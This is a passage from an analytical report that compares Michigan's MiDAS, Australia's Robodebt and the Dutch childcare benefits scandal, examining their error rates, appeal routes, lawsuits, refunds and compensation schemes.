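The 93% and 85% figures are compatible. If the 40,195 findings include all 22,427 from the first review, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the other 17,768. The first batch may have had a higher share of wrong findings. The agency may also have reclassified some cases, since its count of cases with staff involvement fell from about 28,000 in May 2017 to 22,589 in August. The 85% figure is the better estimate for automated findings because it covers more of them.

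The 70% total comes from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). It is consistent with the separate rates for automated and staff-assisted findings, allowing for rounding.

Many accounts apply these percentages to the wrong cases. Michigan Public ran the headline "93% of state unemployment fraud findings were wrong" when the state had reviewed only 42% of the 53,633 findings then known. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) applied the 85% to all 62,784 findings, which would mean about 9,400 more reversals than the agency made.

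Judges reversed or dismissed 64% of the Michigan fraud findings that were appealed and sent 22% back to the agency for another look, according to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan’s jobless benefits program*. They upheld 8% and probably modified the remaining 6%. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) counted every finding that was not upheld as an error, which gave a "92% error rate". But a judge who sends a case back has not decided that the person is innocent, so 64% is a more cautious measure. Neither The Hill nor FOX 17 gives the number of appeals behind these percentages.

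Estimates of how many people Michigan wrongly accused also vary. The common figure of "at least 20,000" matches the 20,965 reversals in the first review. Charette gives a figure of "34,000-plus" people in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, which matches 85% of the 40,195 automated findings. Both figures appear to count findings rather than people, and one person could have several findings. The agency's 62,784 findings concerned 49,910 people. At that ratio, the 43,928 reversals would have affected about 35,000 people.

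### What a reversal in Michigan meant

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The agency had an interest in this explanation because it implied that MiDAS had usually been right about the overpayment and wrong only about intent.

The reasons for the reversals, which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published partway through its review of staff-assisted cases, complicate this account:

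- In 72% of reversals, the agency had averaged a quarter's wages, a practice the U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed.
- In 15%, it had reached the claimant and obtained new information.
- In 7.5%, it had information on file that had arrived after the original decision.
- In 5%, there had been no overpayment at all.
- In 0.5%, the state's appeals body had sent the case back for another decision.

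The agency reversed a finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which it had trouble getting. Many reversals therefore meant that the agency could not prove its accusation, not that it had checked the wages and found the claimant honest. Some of these people had probably cheated, and others probably owed nothing.

The 70% figure is still a good measure of how many fraud findings the agency could not support, though it would be a poor estimate of how many people had received the correct benefits. The state had imposed heavy penalties based on these findings. In July 2017 Michigan also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to the Associated Press (2017).

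The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed findings that involved staff about half as often as fully automated ones. Its *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staff cases as including contact with the claimant, which should have exposed some mistakes. But the computer may also have passed on a different kind of case, so the gap does not show how many errors the staff prevented. The agency still reversed more than four in ten of the findings that involved staff, which is unsurprising because staff could apply the same logic trees as the computer.

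### Robodebt's missing error rate

No single percentage shows how often Robodebt demanded too much, but individual recalculations give some idea of how large the errors could be. Five of the people whose cases the Commonwealth Ombudsman described in 2017 (Mr S and Ms C, D, G and H) were first told they owed a total of $19,155.49. The department's recalculations cut that by 92%, to $1,449.83, and two of the five owed nothing. These people had complained or produced evidence, however, so their original debts may have been less accurate than average.

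The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then heard challenges to Australian government decisions, provides a larger sample. In 431 cases, it was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had used averaging, according to the Royal Commission's count in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In another 114, it accepted averaging as appropriate in the circumstances:

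431 ÷ (431 + 114) ≈ 79%

Other counts are lower. The Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* gives 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging for all or part of a debt. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling robodebt* (2023), Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, refers to 220 rulings against Robodebt at the tribunal's first level.

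All of these counts are very small compared with the number of people affected. The 545 decisions amount to about one for every 800 people with an unlawful debt. A ruling against averaging also meant that the department had failed to prove the debt, though the person might still have owed money.

The government later reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission. Its May 2020 refund plan covered 470,000 debts and 373,000 people (Zhang, 2020, *Robodebt class action settles for $1.2bn*).

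In June 2021 the Federal Court of Australia declared that debts were invalid if the government had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence of steady earnings or anything else to support its assumption. The government cancelled a broader group, which also included debts based only partly on averaging. Neither group can be treated as a count of people who had been honest and owed nothing.

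The factual error rate was probably very high wherever the software averaged income over a full year, because few recipients with earnings had a steady income. Measuring the true rate would have required payslips for a random sample of the debts. The bulk cancellation spared recipients from finding those payslips, but left the size of the errors unknown.

### Why the Dutch scandal has no clean error rate

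Dutch officials could harm a family by checking its application too harshly, stopping its payments because of the childcare agency it used, reclaiming a whole year's benefit, or labelling it guilty of intent or gross negligence. Each step would have its own error rate.

A total of 79,000 people were checked after the risk model selected them, but that figure does not show how many of the checks led to a wrongful cut. In the group investigations, officials stopped payments before looking at individual parents, so nobody could know at the time how many were innocent.

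For all-or-nothing recovery, it is unclear what counts as an error. If a family had paid €800 of a €1,000 contribution, a decision to reclaim the whole benefit was right about the shortfall and lawful according to the courts at the time, but the resulting debt was grossly disproportionate. Counting such cases as correct leaves much of the scandal out of the error rate.

The government reviewed a sample of intent labels and judged 94% unjustified, which is the nearest equivalent to Michigan's figures. If the sample was representative, officials wrongly applied between 23,500 and 32,900 of the 25,000 to 35,000 labels. But as in Michigan, an unjustified label does not prove that the parent was careful or honest.

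Official victim counts cover parents who applied to the compensation scheme and whom officials recognised as victims under its criteria. Those criteria include biased treatment and excessive recovery, so the counts are not limited to false accusations. They also leave out parents who never applied. Because they give no information about correct accusations, they can't be used to calculate the share of accusations that were false.

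The estimate of 26,000 people wrongly treated as frauds does not show how often the accusations were wrong either. Dividing it by the 583,000 households that received childcare benefit in 2020 gives about 4.5%, which is closer to a false positive rate but combines victims from several years with recipients from only one. That figure would also make the system look fairly accurate, because most of those households had never been under suspicion.

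### How often officials got decisions wrong

Officials also make mistakes, so a high error rate alone does not show that automation made matters worse. The best available comparisons come from appeals.

In Australia, people lodged 2,699 appeals against benefit debts between March 2016 and March 2017. The tribunal set aside 960 of the decisions and varied another 132, about 40% in total, according to The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017). Most of the decisions were probably too early to involve Robodebt, so the figure mainly reflects the older process, in which officials averaged income only as a last resort. The tribunal rejected averaged debts in 79% of the decisions that dealt with averaging, about twice the 40% for all debt appeals.

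Michigan has a similar baseline. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's decisions that reached them, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency. By then, staff were making every fraud determination. The 41% is well below the 64% of fraud findings that judges reversed or dismissed in the state auditor's earlier figures, though the two percentages group outcomes differently.

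The same audit found that judges sided with the agency in only 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud, FOX 17 reported. That is higher than the 8% for fraud findings, but it suggests that the agency had wider problems at the time. Automatic fraud findings cannot explain all of them, although lost and unreadable records in MiDAS affected ordinary benefit decisions too. Angelica Haney, for example, lost benefits because the agency had not counted the two dependants she had listed.

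These comparisons suggest that Robodebt and MiDAS did worse than ordinary decision-making. People are more likely to appeal when they think they can win, so the comparisons do not show that officials get 40% of all decisions wrong. A sound baseline would require reinvestigating a random sample of officials' decisions from the beginning.

### The errors that appeals miss

Michigan is unusual because the state later reopened accusations that people had not appealed. People had taken only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, through the appeals process, and judges reversed or dismissed 64% of appealed findings. The agency later reversed 70% of the others. The reviewers and standards differed, but failing to appeal was clearly poor evidence of guilt.

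Even if all those 4,955 appeals had succeeded, they would have accounted for only about a tenth of the errors eventually found. An agency that counted only successful appeals as errors would have reported an error rate of at most 7%.

Appeals can also make the original decision look worse than it was. People often bring facts to a hearing that the agency did not have, so a decision may be reasonable given the evidence on file and still be wrong. This excuse is weaker when the agency failed to ask for the evidence or lost it.

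The figures also leave out mistakes that benefit the person. In the example at the start of this section, the software missed 200 cheats, none of whom would appear in a review of accusations. In the later Michigan audit, auditors examined 25 misrepresentation cases and found that the agency had failed to assess penalties or had assessed them inaccurately in 84% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. That sample is too small to give a precise rate, but it is enough to show that the software could be badly wrong without falsely accusing anyone.

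The table below groups the results by who judged them. The appeal figures are the most useful for comparing automated decisions with ordinary ones, because people outside the agency decided the appeals.

| Decisions examined | Share changed or rejected | Who judged them | What "wrong" meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Appeals** | | | |
| Michigan fraud findings | 64%, or up to 92% including cases modified or sent back | Judges | The finding did not stand |
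| Robodebt averaging, 545 decisions | 79% | Tribunal | Averaging did not establish an accurate debt |
| Australian benefit debts, mostly before Robodebt, 2,699 appeals | 40% | Tribunal | The debt decision was set aside or varied |
| All Michigan agency decisions appealed, year to September 2016 | 41% | Judges | The decision was reversed or modified |
| **Official reviews** | | | |
| Michigan automated fraud findings, 40,195 | 85% | The agency | It could not support the fraud finding |
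| Michigan findings with staff involvement, 22,589 | 44% | The agency | It could not support the fraud finding |
| Dutch intent labels, a sample | 94% | The government | The label was unjustified by 2020 standards |
| Australian Penalty Zone failures | More than 25% | Services Australia officials | The failure did not justify a penalty |
| English variable-limit cameras, over 6 million activations | About 0.04% | National Highways | The camera and the sign were out of step |

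## How people contested the decisions, and what worked

Judges and tribunal members rejected most of the automated accusations that reached them, but few people got that far. In Michigan, people appealed about 7% of the fraud findings. For Robodebt, the share was one debt in 2,000, according to *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026). Terry Carney, a law professor, had himself ruled against the scheme as a tribunal member. He seems to count only the rulings against income averaging. Including the 114 decisions that accepted it raises the share to about one in 1,460.

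### Obstacles to an appeal

Many notices in Michigan and Australia went to online accounts or addresses that people no longer used, which left people unable to appeal decisions they didn't know about. In Michigan, the 30-day appeal period ran even if the person hadn't seen the notice.

People who did see a letter often could not tell what they had supposedly done wrong, which made it hard to know what to argue. Robodebt's letters did not explain why or how the debt had arisen, according to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Dutch parents lost their benefit without being given reasons, NL Times reported in *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). A Robodebt recipient who checked the tax office's yearly total would often have found it correct, and had little chance of spotting the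 mistake without knowing about the averaging.

Australia's Royal Commission heard that Centrelink refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements. People also had to go through an internal review before the tribunal would hear their case. Bouwmeester writes that Dutch parents sometimes waited years for an answer to their objections, and that the tax authority obstructed their attempts to reapply for the benefit in the meantime.

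Cost was less of a barrier at the Australian tribunal than it would be in court, because benefit appeals there are free and many people represent themselves, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). But the average Robodebt was about $4,070, so a lawyer could easily have cost more than the debt. Some people paid the debt by borrowing or by withdrawing retirement savings early. Paying may have been a sensible choice for someone who was ill or frightened of debt collectors, but the agency could treat the payment as a sign that the debt was right. In Michigan and the Netherlands, the sums were often large enough to justify hiring a lawyer, but the people asked to pay them had usually just lost the income they needed to hire one.

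The appeals system could not have coped if many more people had used it. In the 11 months to May 2024, people lodged 9,068 tribunal cases about Services Australia's decisions, or roughly 9,900 a year. If 10% of the 433,000 people with unlawful Robodebts had appealed, they would have lodged 43,300 cases, more than four years' worth at that rate. Michigan did develop a backlog, with more than 26,000 appeals waiting at one point.

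### Hundreds of rulings against Robodebt

Tribunal members questioned income averaging as early as 2016, according to a minister's answer published by the Australian Department of Social Services. In early 2017, before one hearing, the tribunal directed the department to explain in writing why the debts were lawful. The department's response gave no legal basis for them, according to Austaxpolicy.

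The tribunal members who ruled against income averaging reasoned, much as the Solicitor-General later would, that the department had to prove the debt even if the recipient had no payslips. Carney, a former tribunal member, made this argument publicly in *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) and complained that Australia's legal safeguards had failed to expose the problem.

They failed partly because of how the tribunal worked. It had two tiers, and the first did not publish its decisions on benefits. A ruling there settled one person's debt but did not oblige the department to treat the next person differently. The department could appeal to the second tier, where the hearing and the decision would be public, but it never did so over averaging. The only Robodebt case that had reached the second tier by the time of the Austaxpolicy article was a recipient's appeal. The department had already accepted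 that it needed the actual fortnightly figures, but the recipient thought the debt was still too high.

The department obeyed each tribunal ruling in the individual case, kept it out of public view and continued averaging everyone else's income. Carney calls this "gaming" the tribunal. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in these decisions, and that not appealing them had shielded the government from bad publicity.

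There is also evidence of neglect. Neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or bringing important ones to senior officials. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted she had never read an important 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Neither neglect nor gaming helped the recipients, and the two are compatible, since an official who doesn't read the rulings never has to decide whether to appeal.

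The delay affected more than half of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. On the highest plausible count, the department had raised averaged debts against about 200,000 people by late January 2017, so the others must have received theirs later, when the tribunal was already rejecting averaging.

The ombudsman could have examined the scheme as a whole without waiting for individuals to appeal. But the 2017 investigation did not settle whether averaging was lawful, and an official had misled the ombudsman's office. Since 2025, the law has required public servants to actively assist the ombudsman.

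### Masterton, Amato and the class action

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought two test cases in the Federal Court in 2019. A ruling there would be public, and the government would find it much harder to limit its effect to one person.

Madeleine Masterton sued in February. The department then recalculated her debt as zero, which let the government argue that there was nothing left for the court to decide. As long as people sue one at a time, an agency can drop each challenged debt and keep using the method that produced it.

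Deanna Amato sued in June. Her case was harder to end by cancelling the debt because the government had already taken her tax refund. It cancelled the debt and returned the money, but she could still claim interest, and that claim depended on whether the government had been entitled to take the refund. By then the government also had the Solicitor-General's advice against relying on averages.

The government gave in, and on 27 November 2019 the court made orders that both sides had agreed to. According to the orders, the averaged tax data could not have satisfied an official that Amato owed the alleged debt. Without a valid debt, the government had no basis for adding the 10% penalty or taking her refund.

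The Federal Court's orders concerned one person's debt, and the government conceded that the debt was unlawful instead of arguing the point at trial. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* is therefore slightly too broad in saying that the court ruled the scheme unlawful. But the same reasoning applied to anyone whose debt rested only on income averaging, and the government had stopped raising such debts earlier in the month the orders were made.

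The class action, brought by the law firm Gordon Legal, extended the argument to hundreds of thousands of people who had not sued, so the government could no longer end the case by cancelling one recipient's debt. The two sides settled at the end of 2020, and the court never had to decide whether the government had also been negligent. In the 2021 judgment on the settlement, the judge wrote that the hardship "could have been avoided had the Commonwealth paid heed to the Tribunal decisions".

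Australia replaced its Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. Carney writes that first-tier rulings against the government can no longer stay hidden, as the Robodebt ones did, and that a new panel can give more authoritative decisions. The new tribunal's leaders must also refer systemic problems to ministers, department heads or an advisory council, and annual reports must disclose the referrals and responses.

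A department may not follow a ruling even when it is public. In August 2024, shortly before the change, the public second tier of the old tribunal ruled against the way Centrelink had divided some people's earnings between payment periods. Two months later, the Department of Social Services announced that it would review the affected debts according to its own reading of the law. The Federal Court later agreed, for different reasons, that the method had been unlawful, but found that a 2020 amendment had made it lawful from then on. In November 2025 the High Court, Australia's highest, agreed to hear a further appeal.

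### Three lawsuits in Michigan

In Michigan, the lawsuits were mostly about harm the agency had already done. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, four months after the United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center and several accused people sued in federal court. The suit may have added to the pressure, but the agency's director said employees had warned her about the findings.

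Federal courts generally can't make a state pay damages, but they can order its officials to respect the US Constitution in future. The union's case therefore focused on how the agency treated people. Under a February 2017 settlement, the agency would tell claimants when it accused them of fraud and give them time to respond, according to Hector's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*. Michigan was also halting collection from everyone the agency had accused while the automatic system was running. This was probably the most urgent change for people losing part of every pay cheque.

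Grant Bauserman filed a class action seeking money in a state court in September 2015. It took seven years and two rulings from the Michigan Supreme Court.

The 2019 ruling held that the six-month period for bringing this kind of claim against the state began when the agency first took money. The agency had argued that the period began when it issued the fraud notice. That would have made Bauserman's claim too late, because he sued nine months after the notice, though only three months after the agency took his tax refund. Under the agency's rule, people who never saw their notices could also have lost the right to sue before the agency took any money from them.

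The ruling still excluded many people. According to the State of Michigan, people could join the class action only if the agency first collected money from them on or after 9 March 2015. In 2017 the Detroit Free Press had reported a much earlier cut-off, September 2012. The court's rule would have excluded Kristen Mendyk, because the agency first took her money in May 2014. Jason Doss, who discovered his debt when money disappeared from his pay in March 2015, might have qualified, depending on the day.

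In 2022 the court held that the claimants could seek damages from Michigan for violations of the state constitution, which forbids the state to take property without due process. No statute expressly gave people a right to sue for such damages. The agency argued that the legislature should create any such right, and that people already had an appeals process. But a constitutional right would give people little protection if the state could violate it without facing a claim for the harm. The dissenting judges thought the legislature should make that choice, a reasonable concern given that taxpayers would pay. The court did not decide how much anyone had lost, and the case settled later that year.

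The five claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS* also sued companies involved in MiDAS, which raised the question of whether a private company is liable when a system it builds for a government violates people's rights. US civil rights law applies mainly to officials, so the claimants had to show that the companies had in effect acted for the state and helped cause the violation. The companies replied that the agency alone controlled the rules.

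The case was a poor test of that question because the appeal judges concluded that four of the five had received some notice. It is hard to hold a software company responsible for denying people a hearing they could have requested. A claimant the agency had never reached might have had a stronger case.

### Years of lost appeals in the Netherlands

Unlike Robodebt recipients, Dutch parents had their cases heard by the highest administrative court, the Council of State, but for years they lost.

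Some lower courts tried to be more lenient. In 2013, for example, a Rotterdam court tried to make repayments more proportionate. But the Council of State consistently overruled such judgments, Bouwmeester writes. Each defeat gave the tax authority another precedent for reclaiming everything from other parents.

The Council of State had long read the law as giving the tax authority no discretion over how much to reclaim. In two judgments on 23 October 2019, it reversed that reading, although the relevant law had not changed. It held that the authority could decide how much to reclaim, and that the harm to a parent must not be out of proportion to the purpose of the decision.

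In a 2021 report on its own conduct, the Council of State acknowledged that parents had not received the protection they were entitled to expect. Its president said it had focused too much on keeping the law consistent and had gone along with the failures of parliament and the government for too long. He also said that lower courts had offered little resistance to the strict reading, but that the Council should have followed up on attempts such as Rotterdam's. His complaint about the lower courts is a bit unfair, since the Council had overruled the ones that did resist.

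The Venice Commission, which advises European countries on constitutional law, thought the strict reading had lasted partly because Dutch judges traditionally defer to parliament. In a democracy, judges shouldn't rewrite a law merely because they dislike it. But a more lenient reading would not have required them to defy parliament, since the government's own lawyer had seen room for a proportional calculation in 2009.

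### The people who kept asking

Much of the pressure for change came from outside the courts. The lawyer Eva González Pérez represented many of the parents in the CAF 11 case. They had all used the same childcare agency, so she could see that the tax authority had stopped their payments as a group. A lawyer representing only one of them might have assumed that the problem was in the paperwork.

In 2013 the national ombudsman warned about the effect of repayments on vulnerable people, and in 2015 about the need to consider individual circumstances. The ombudsman's August 2017 report on CAF 11 had more influence, perhaps because it described what officials had done to a particular group of families. But an ombudsman can only recommend a remedy, and the tax authority continued to reclaim whole years of benefit for another two years.

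Journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis of *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws investigated the affair and kept it in the news. In parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten pressed ministers for answers. Leijten belonged to the opposition Socialist Party, but Omtzigt's party, the Christian Democrats, was part of the government.

Parents, their lawyer, journalists and MPs needed one another's help. According to Bouwmeester, the government routinely refused to give MPs documents on the grounds that they contained officials' "personal opinions on policy". Parents and their lawyer knew what had happened in individual cases, and journalists could find and publish documents that helped MPs ask more precise questions, which ministers then had to answer in public.

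It is hard to know how much this influenced the Council of State. By October 2019 the affair was well known, and the judges had probably read about it. But the judgments rested on the law's wording and the principle of proportionality, both of which parents' lawyers could have cited years earlier.

### Parents still refused an explanation

On 11 November 2019, parents went to the tax authority's office and asked for their files. The state secretary, Menno Snel, promised they would have them within a month, an MP recalled in Tweede Kamer's *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt* (2026). More than six years later, parliament was still debating why many parents did not have their files.

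The debate followed *Toeslagenouders opnieuw slachtoffer* (Hakkenes, 2026), an article about an internal memo. In the memo, written in September 2025, legal specialists at Toeslagen said that it did not give parents the documents explaining why officials had labelled them guilty of intent or gross negligence. They attributed this to "an internal working agreement" and acknowledged that the practice was in tension with the law on disclosure and would not survive an appeal.

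Ymre Schuurmans, a law professor, told the newspaper that withholding the documents was unlawful and that she knew of no other public body that did so deliberately and regularly. Leiden University's *Parents in Dutch child benefits affair penalised again by Tax Office’s lack* (2026) points out that without the documents, parents can't show a court why they think a decision is wrong. Khadija Bozia, who chairs a group of lawyers representing parents, said the practice was continuing.

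The new state secretary, Eerenberg, denied in March 2026 that officials had ever deliberately withheld documents. He called the memo an unfinished discussion paper that had led to no decision, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Vlottes (PVV) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). Producing every parent's complete file had taken too long and caused long queues, so since late 2023 officials had supplied a smaller set of 35 standard items, adding other relevant documents on request.

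The queues were real, but this doesn't fully answer the criticism. An unfinished memo can still describe current practice accurately, and a ministry spokesman had already told Hakkenes that this one described the working method set up when the compensation agency began. The standard file includes the conclusion about whether a parent had the label, but a parent who wants to challenge that conclusion needs the evidence behind it.

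About 2,500 of the 43,000 recognised victims qualified solely because of the label, according to a January 2026 note from DG Toeslagen, the finance ministry's benefits directorate. If officials wrongly recorded that a parent had never had the label, that parent might lose their only route to compensation.

The compensation scheme has also struggled with appeals from parents, who had already waited years for answers about their benefits. Leiden University (2024) reported that the scheme had received about 12,000 objections by early September 2024 and settled only 3,600 of them.

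### How long each route took

The table gives the time from an early challenge to the end of the practice. It does not show that the challenge caused the practice to end.

| Route | Early challenge | What stopped | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt tribunal appeals | First rulings questioning averaging, 2016 | Debts based solely on averaging, November 2019 | About three years |
| Robodebt test cases | Masterton sues, February 2019 | The same | Nine months |
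| Michigan federal suit | Union and others sue, April 2015 | Automatic fraud findings, August 2015 | Four months |
| The same suit | April 2015 | Collection of the resulting debts, early 2017 | Nearly two years |
| Dutch court appeals | Council of State upholds full repayment, December 2012 | All-or-nothing recovery, late 2019 | Almost seven years |
| Dutch ombudsman's CAF 11 report | August 2017 | The same | Just over two years |

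The test cases look fast partly because they started late. By 2019, lawyers challenging Robodebt could use two years of tribunal reasoning, published criticism and newspaper reports. A court case in 2016 would have had less to build on, and the government might have defended it to the end. Starting earlier would still have been worth trying, since even a three-year case would have finished at about the same time as the 2019 cases.

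Michigan's agency quickly stopped making automatic findings but was slow to stop collecting on the old ones. Anyone suing over a similar system should probably ask for an end to both at once. In England, a driver's challenge raised a problem with faulty motorway cameras. The roads agency stopped sending data from those cameras to police about five weeks after it reported the problem. Camera fines are easier to suspend because the government's budget forecasts don't depend on them in the same way.

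### Whether individual appeals can correct a systemic fault

Carney argues that relying on individual appeals to correct a systemic error is bound to fail. So few people appealed that even a tribunal that decided every case correctly would have left nearly all the other debts in place.

In its *Government response*, the Australian Government also accepted that the country's checks and balances should have stopped the scheme long before the court did. The experience of Dutch parents weakens the case for individual appeals even more, because when they lost, the tax authority gained legal support for treating other families the same way.

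But many of the successful challenges began with individuals. Amato challenged a single debt, and Bauserman was one of a few named plaintiffs in a case about thousands of people. González Pérez built her argument from separate families' files. Because some people in Michigan appealed, the state's auditor could report that judges were rejecting most fraud findings. Without these cases, critics would have had much less proof of what the systems were doing.

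Carney is right about appeals that affect only one person's debt, but an individual case can do much more if its result applies to other people or reveals a pattern. This depends largely on things the appellant can't control, such as whether the tribunal publishes its decision and whether the agency appeals. It also depends on somebody noticing that the cases are alike. The Australian tribunal had not marked which of its cases were Robodebts, so the Royal Commission's staff had to count them years later by going through the decisions. If the tribunal had recorded which system produced each debt, a clerk could have seen the pattern in 2017.

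## Repayment, compensation and who was held responsible

A government that has taken money wrongly can return it, pay for the harm it caused, and sanction the people responsible. Refunds were usually the simplest, because the agencies had records of what they had collected. Compensation for harm required someone to decide who had suffered and how much. Sanctions depended on proving what particular officials had known, and very few people were sanctioned.

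### Robodebt's refunds and settlements

From 2020, the Australian government refunded about A$751 million and cancelled roughly A$1 billion that it had demanded but never collected. The refunds did not make up for the shifts Ms C missed while on the phone to Centrelink, or the interest on a loan taken out to pay a false debt.

The first class action settlement, which the court approved in 2021, added $112 million. Shared among the 381,000 people who had paid, that would be about $294 each before legal costs.

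In June 2026 a Federal Court judge, Jonathan Beach, approved a much larger settlement. About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026):

$475,000,000 ÷ 125,000 = $3,800 on average

The claimants number fewer than a third of the 433,000 people who received unlawful debts.

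The first settlement did not take account of evidence the Royal Commission later uncovered, including the legal warnings of 2014 and 2018. Those warnings are relevant to misfeasance in public office, a legal wrong that broadly requires an official to have known that they were exceeding their powers and likely to cause harm, or to have been recklessly indifferent to both. An honest mistake is not enough, however harmful. The recipients' lawyers appealed against the first settlement and obtained the extra money. Because this was done through another settlement, the court did not have to decide whether anyone had committed misfeasance.

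In September 2026 the government announced a law to exempt the compensation from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without an exemption, the compensation might have reduced recipients' current benefits. The payments were due before the end of the year.

### What the A$2.4 billion total includes

SBS News puts the cost of Robodebt to the government at more than $2.4 billion, without a breakdown. Three published figures add up to about that amount:

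| Item | Counted in the total (A$ million) | Actually paid out (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Debts the government withdrew | 1,763 | 751 |
| First settlement | 112 | 112 |
| Second settlement, including costs | 548.5 | 548.5 |
| **Total** | **2,423.5** | **1,411.5** |

If this is how the total was reached, about $1 billion of it is money the government never received. The second settlement includes the $475 million in compensation and up to $13.5 million in legal costs. The remaining $60 million is probably for administering the payments.

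The government had expected to save $1.7 billion, mostly through Robodebt. It collected $751 million, refunded all of it and then agreed to pay another $660.5 million in settlements. This loss does not include the cost of running and investigating the scheme. The government also gave up any genuine overpayments among the cancelled debts, some of which it could have recovered lawfully using payslips.

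### Michigan's cut-off date

Michigan's unemployment agency announced US$20.8 million in refunds when it finished its review of fraud findings in 2017. The state resisted compensating people for the harm for another five years. David Vela, whom the agency accused of owing more than $25,000, told a radio programme that he had worked 12-hour days after it began taking his wages. Dana Nessel called the agency's conduct "egregious" while campaigning for attorney general in 2018. Once in office, she appealed against the claimants' case, according to Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused*.

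Nessel agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022, after the state lost in the Michigan Supreme Court. A judge gave final approval 15 months later, and Bridge Michigan reported that about 3,200 people would share the money:

$20,000,000 ÷ 3,200 = $6,250 on average, before lawyers' fees

Michael Pitt, a lawyer for the claimants, said everyone in the group would receive more than they had lost, and that people who had suffered a traumatic event would get substantially more.

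The group was small because the six-month limit on claims excluded anyone from whom the agency had first taken money before 9 March 2015, even if the deductions continued for another year.

Michigan Public estimates that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people, and the agency's own figures suggest about 35,000. On either count, fewer than one in ten shared in the settlement. Many of the others had no money taken but still lived with a fraud accusation and a large debt.

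Time limits stop governments from facing claims indefinitely. This limit was harsh because people had to sue while the agency was still defending its findings, two years before it finished reviewing them. It also kept the state's costs low. The settlement was less than half of the $52 million that Bridge Michigan reports MiDAS cost.

### A flat €30,000 for Dutch parents

The Dutch government first expected several thousand victims. In early 2021 it offered each of them €30,000 after a "light check", LINDA. reported. Parents owed more would get the rest later, and those owed less could keep the difference. By the deadline of 15 February, 25,946 people had applied. Officials approved almost 15,500 of them, and more than 11,000 were due to be paid by the start of May.

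A slower assessment of each parent's case followed. By the end of 2025, officials had recognised 43,753 victims, according to the state secretary's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). About 60% received €30,000 and the rest received more, for an average of €40,400. About a third of the recognised parents, 14,805, had been turned away at the first check.

The basic payments came to just over €1.7 billion, about a quarter of the €6.9 billion that the whole recovery operation had cost by then. The total cost could reach €11.6 billion. The government also paid off private debts for 15,502 parents, an average of €13,921 each. The organisation handling the claims had the equivalent of 2,320 full-time staff in January 2025.

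The tougher checks of 2013 were meant to save €25 million a year. If Toeslagen met that target every year until 2019, it saved about €175 million. By the end of 2025, the repair had cost nearly 40 times as much. Not all of that cost resulted from the tougher checks, because Toeslagen had been reclaiming whole years of benefit since before 2013.

| | Money returned | Main compensation scheme | Average payment | Who received it |
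|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A$751 million | A$475 million | A$3,800 | About 125,000 registered claimants |
| Michigan | US$20.8 million | US$20 million | US$6,250 | About 3,200 people |
| Netherlands | Included in the next column | Over €1.7 billion | €40,400 | 43,753 recognised victims |

The Dutch payments are larger partly because the debts were larger and the average includes refunds of money that parents had wrongly been made to repay. The Dutch government also chose a high minimum payment, while the Australian and Michigan sums came from negotiations with claimants' lawyers.

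### Claims for larger losses

Dutch parents who lost more than the basic payment covers can claim for the rest. At first, a committee examined each parent's losses in detail. The Dutch Ministry of Finance estimated in July 2026 that clearing the queue of claims this way would take another 10 to 20 years.

The Dutch government has therefore been moving parents to two simpler routes, one run by a foundation called SGH and the other a government service called MijnHerstel. Both offer a fixed sum for each harmful event. The Ministerie van Financiën explained in March that parents have to show that the event plausibly happened but don't need formal proof. Officials usually accept that the benefit cut caused the event. They ask for more evidence from some parents who repaid less than €2,000 a year, since such a small debt is less likely to have caused someone to lose their home.

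A parent whose losses exceed the fixed sums can ask for an individual calculation, but must then show that both the cause and the amount of the losses are plausible. The individual calculation may be lower than the fixed offer, and a parent who rejects that offer can't return to it. Someone who lost a business ten years ago must therefore decide whether the old accounts are good enough evidence to justify giving up a guaranteed payment.

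The fixed sums in SGH's agreements since the summer of 2024 average more than €76,000, according to the Tweede Kamer document. The simpler routes are also slow. More than 20,000 parents had applied by June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000. MijnHerstel produced only about 75 signed agreements in its first six months.

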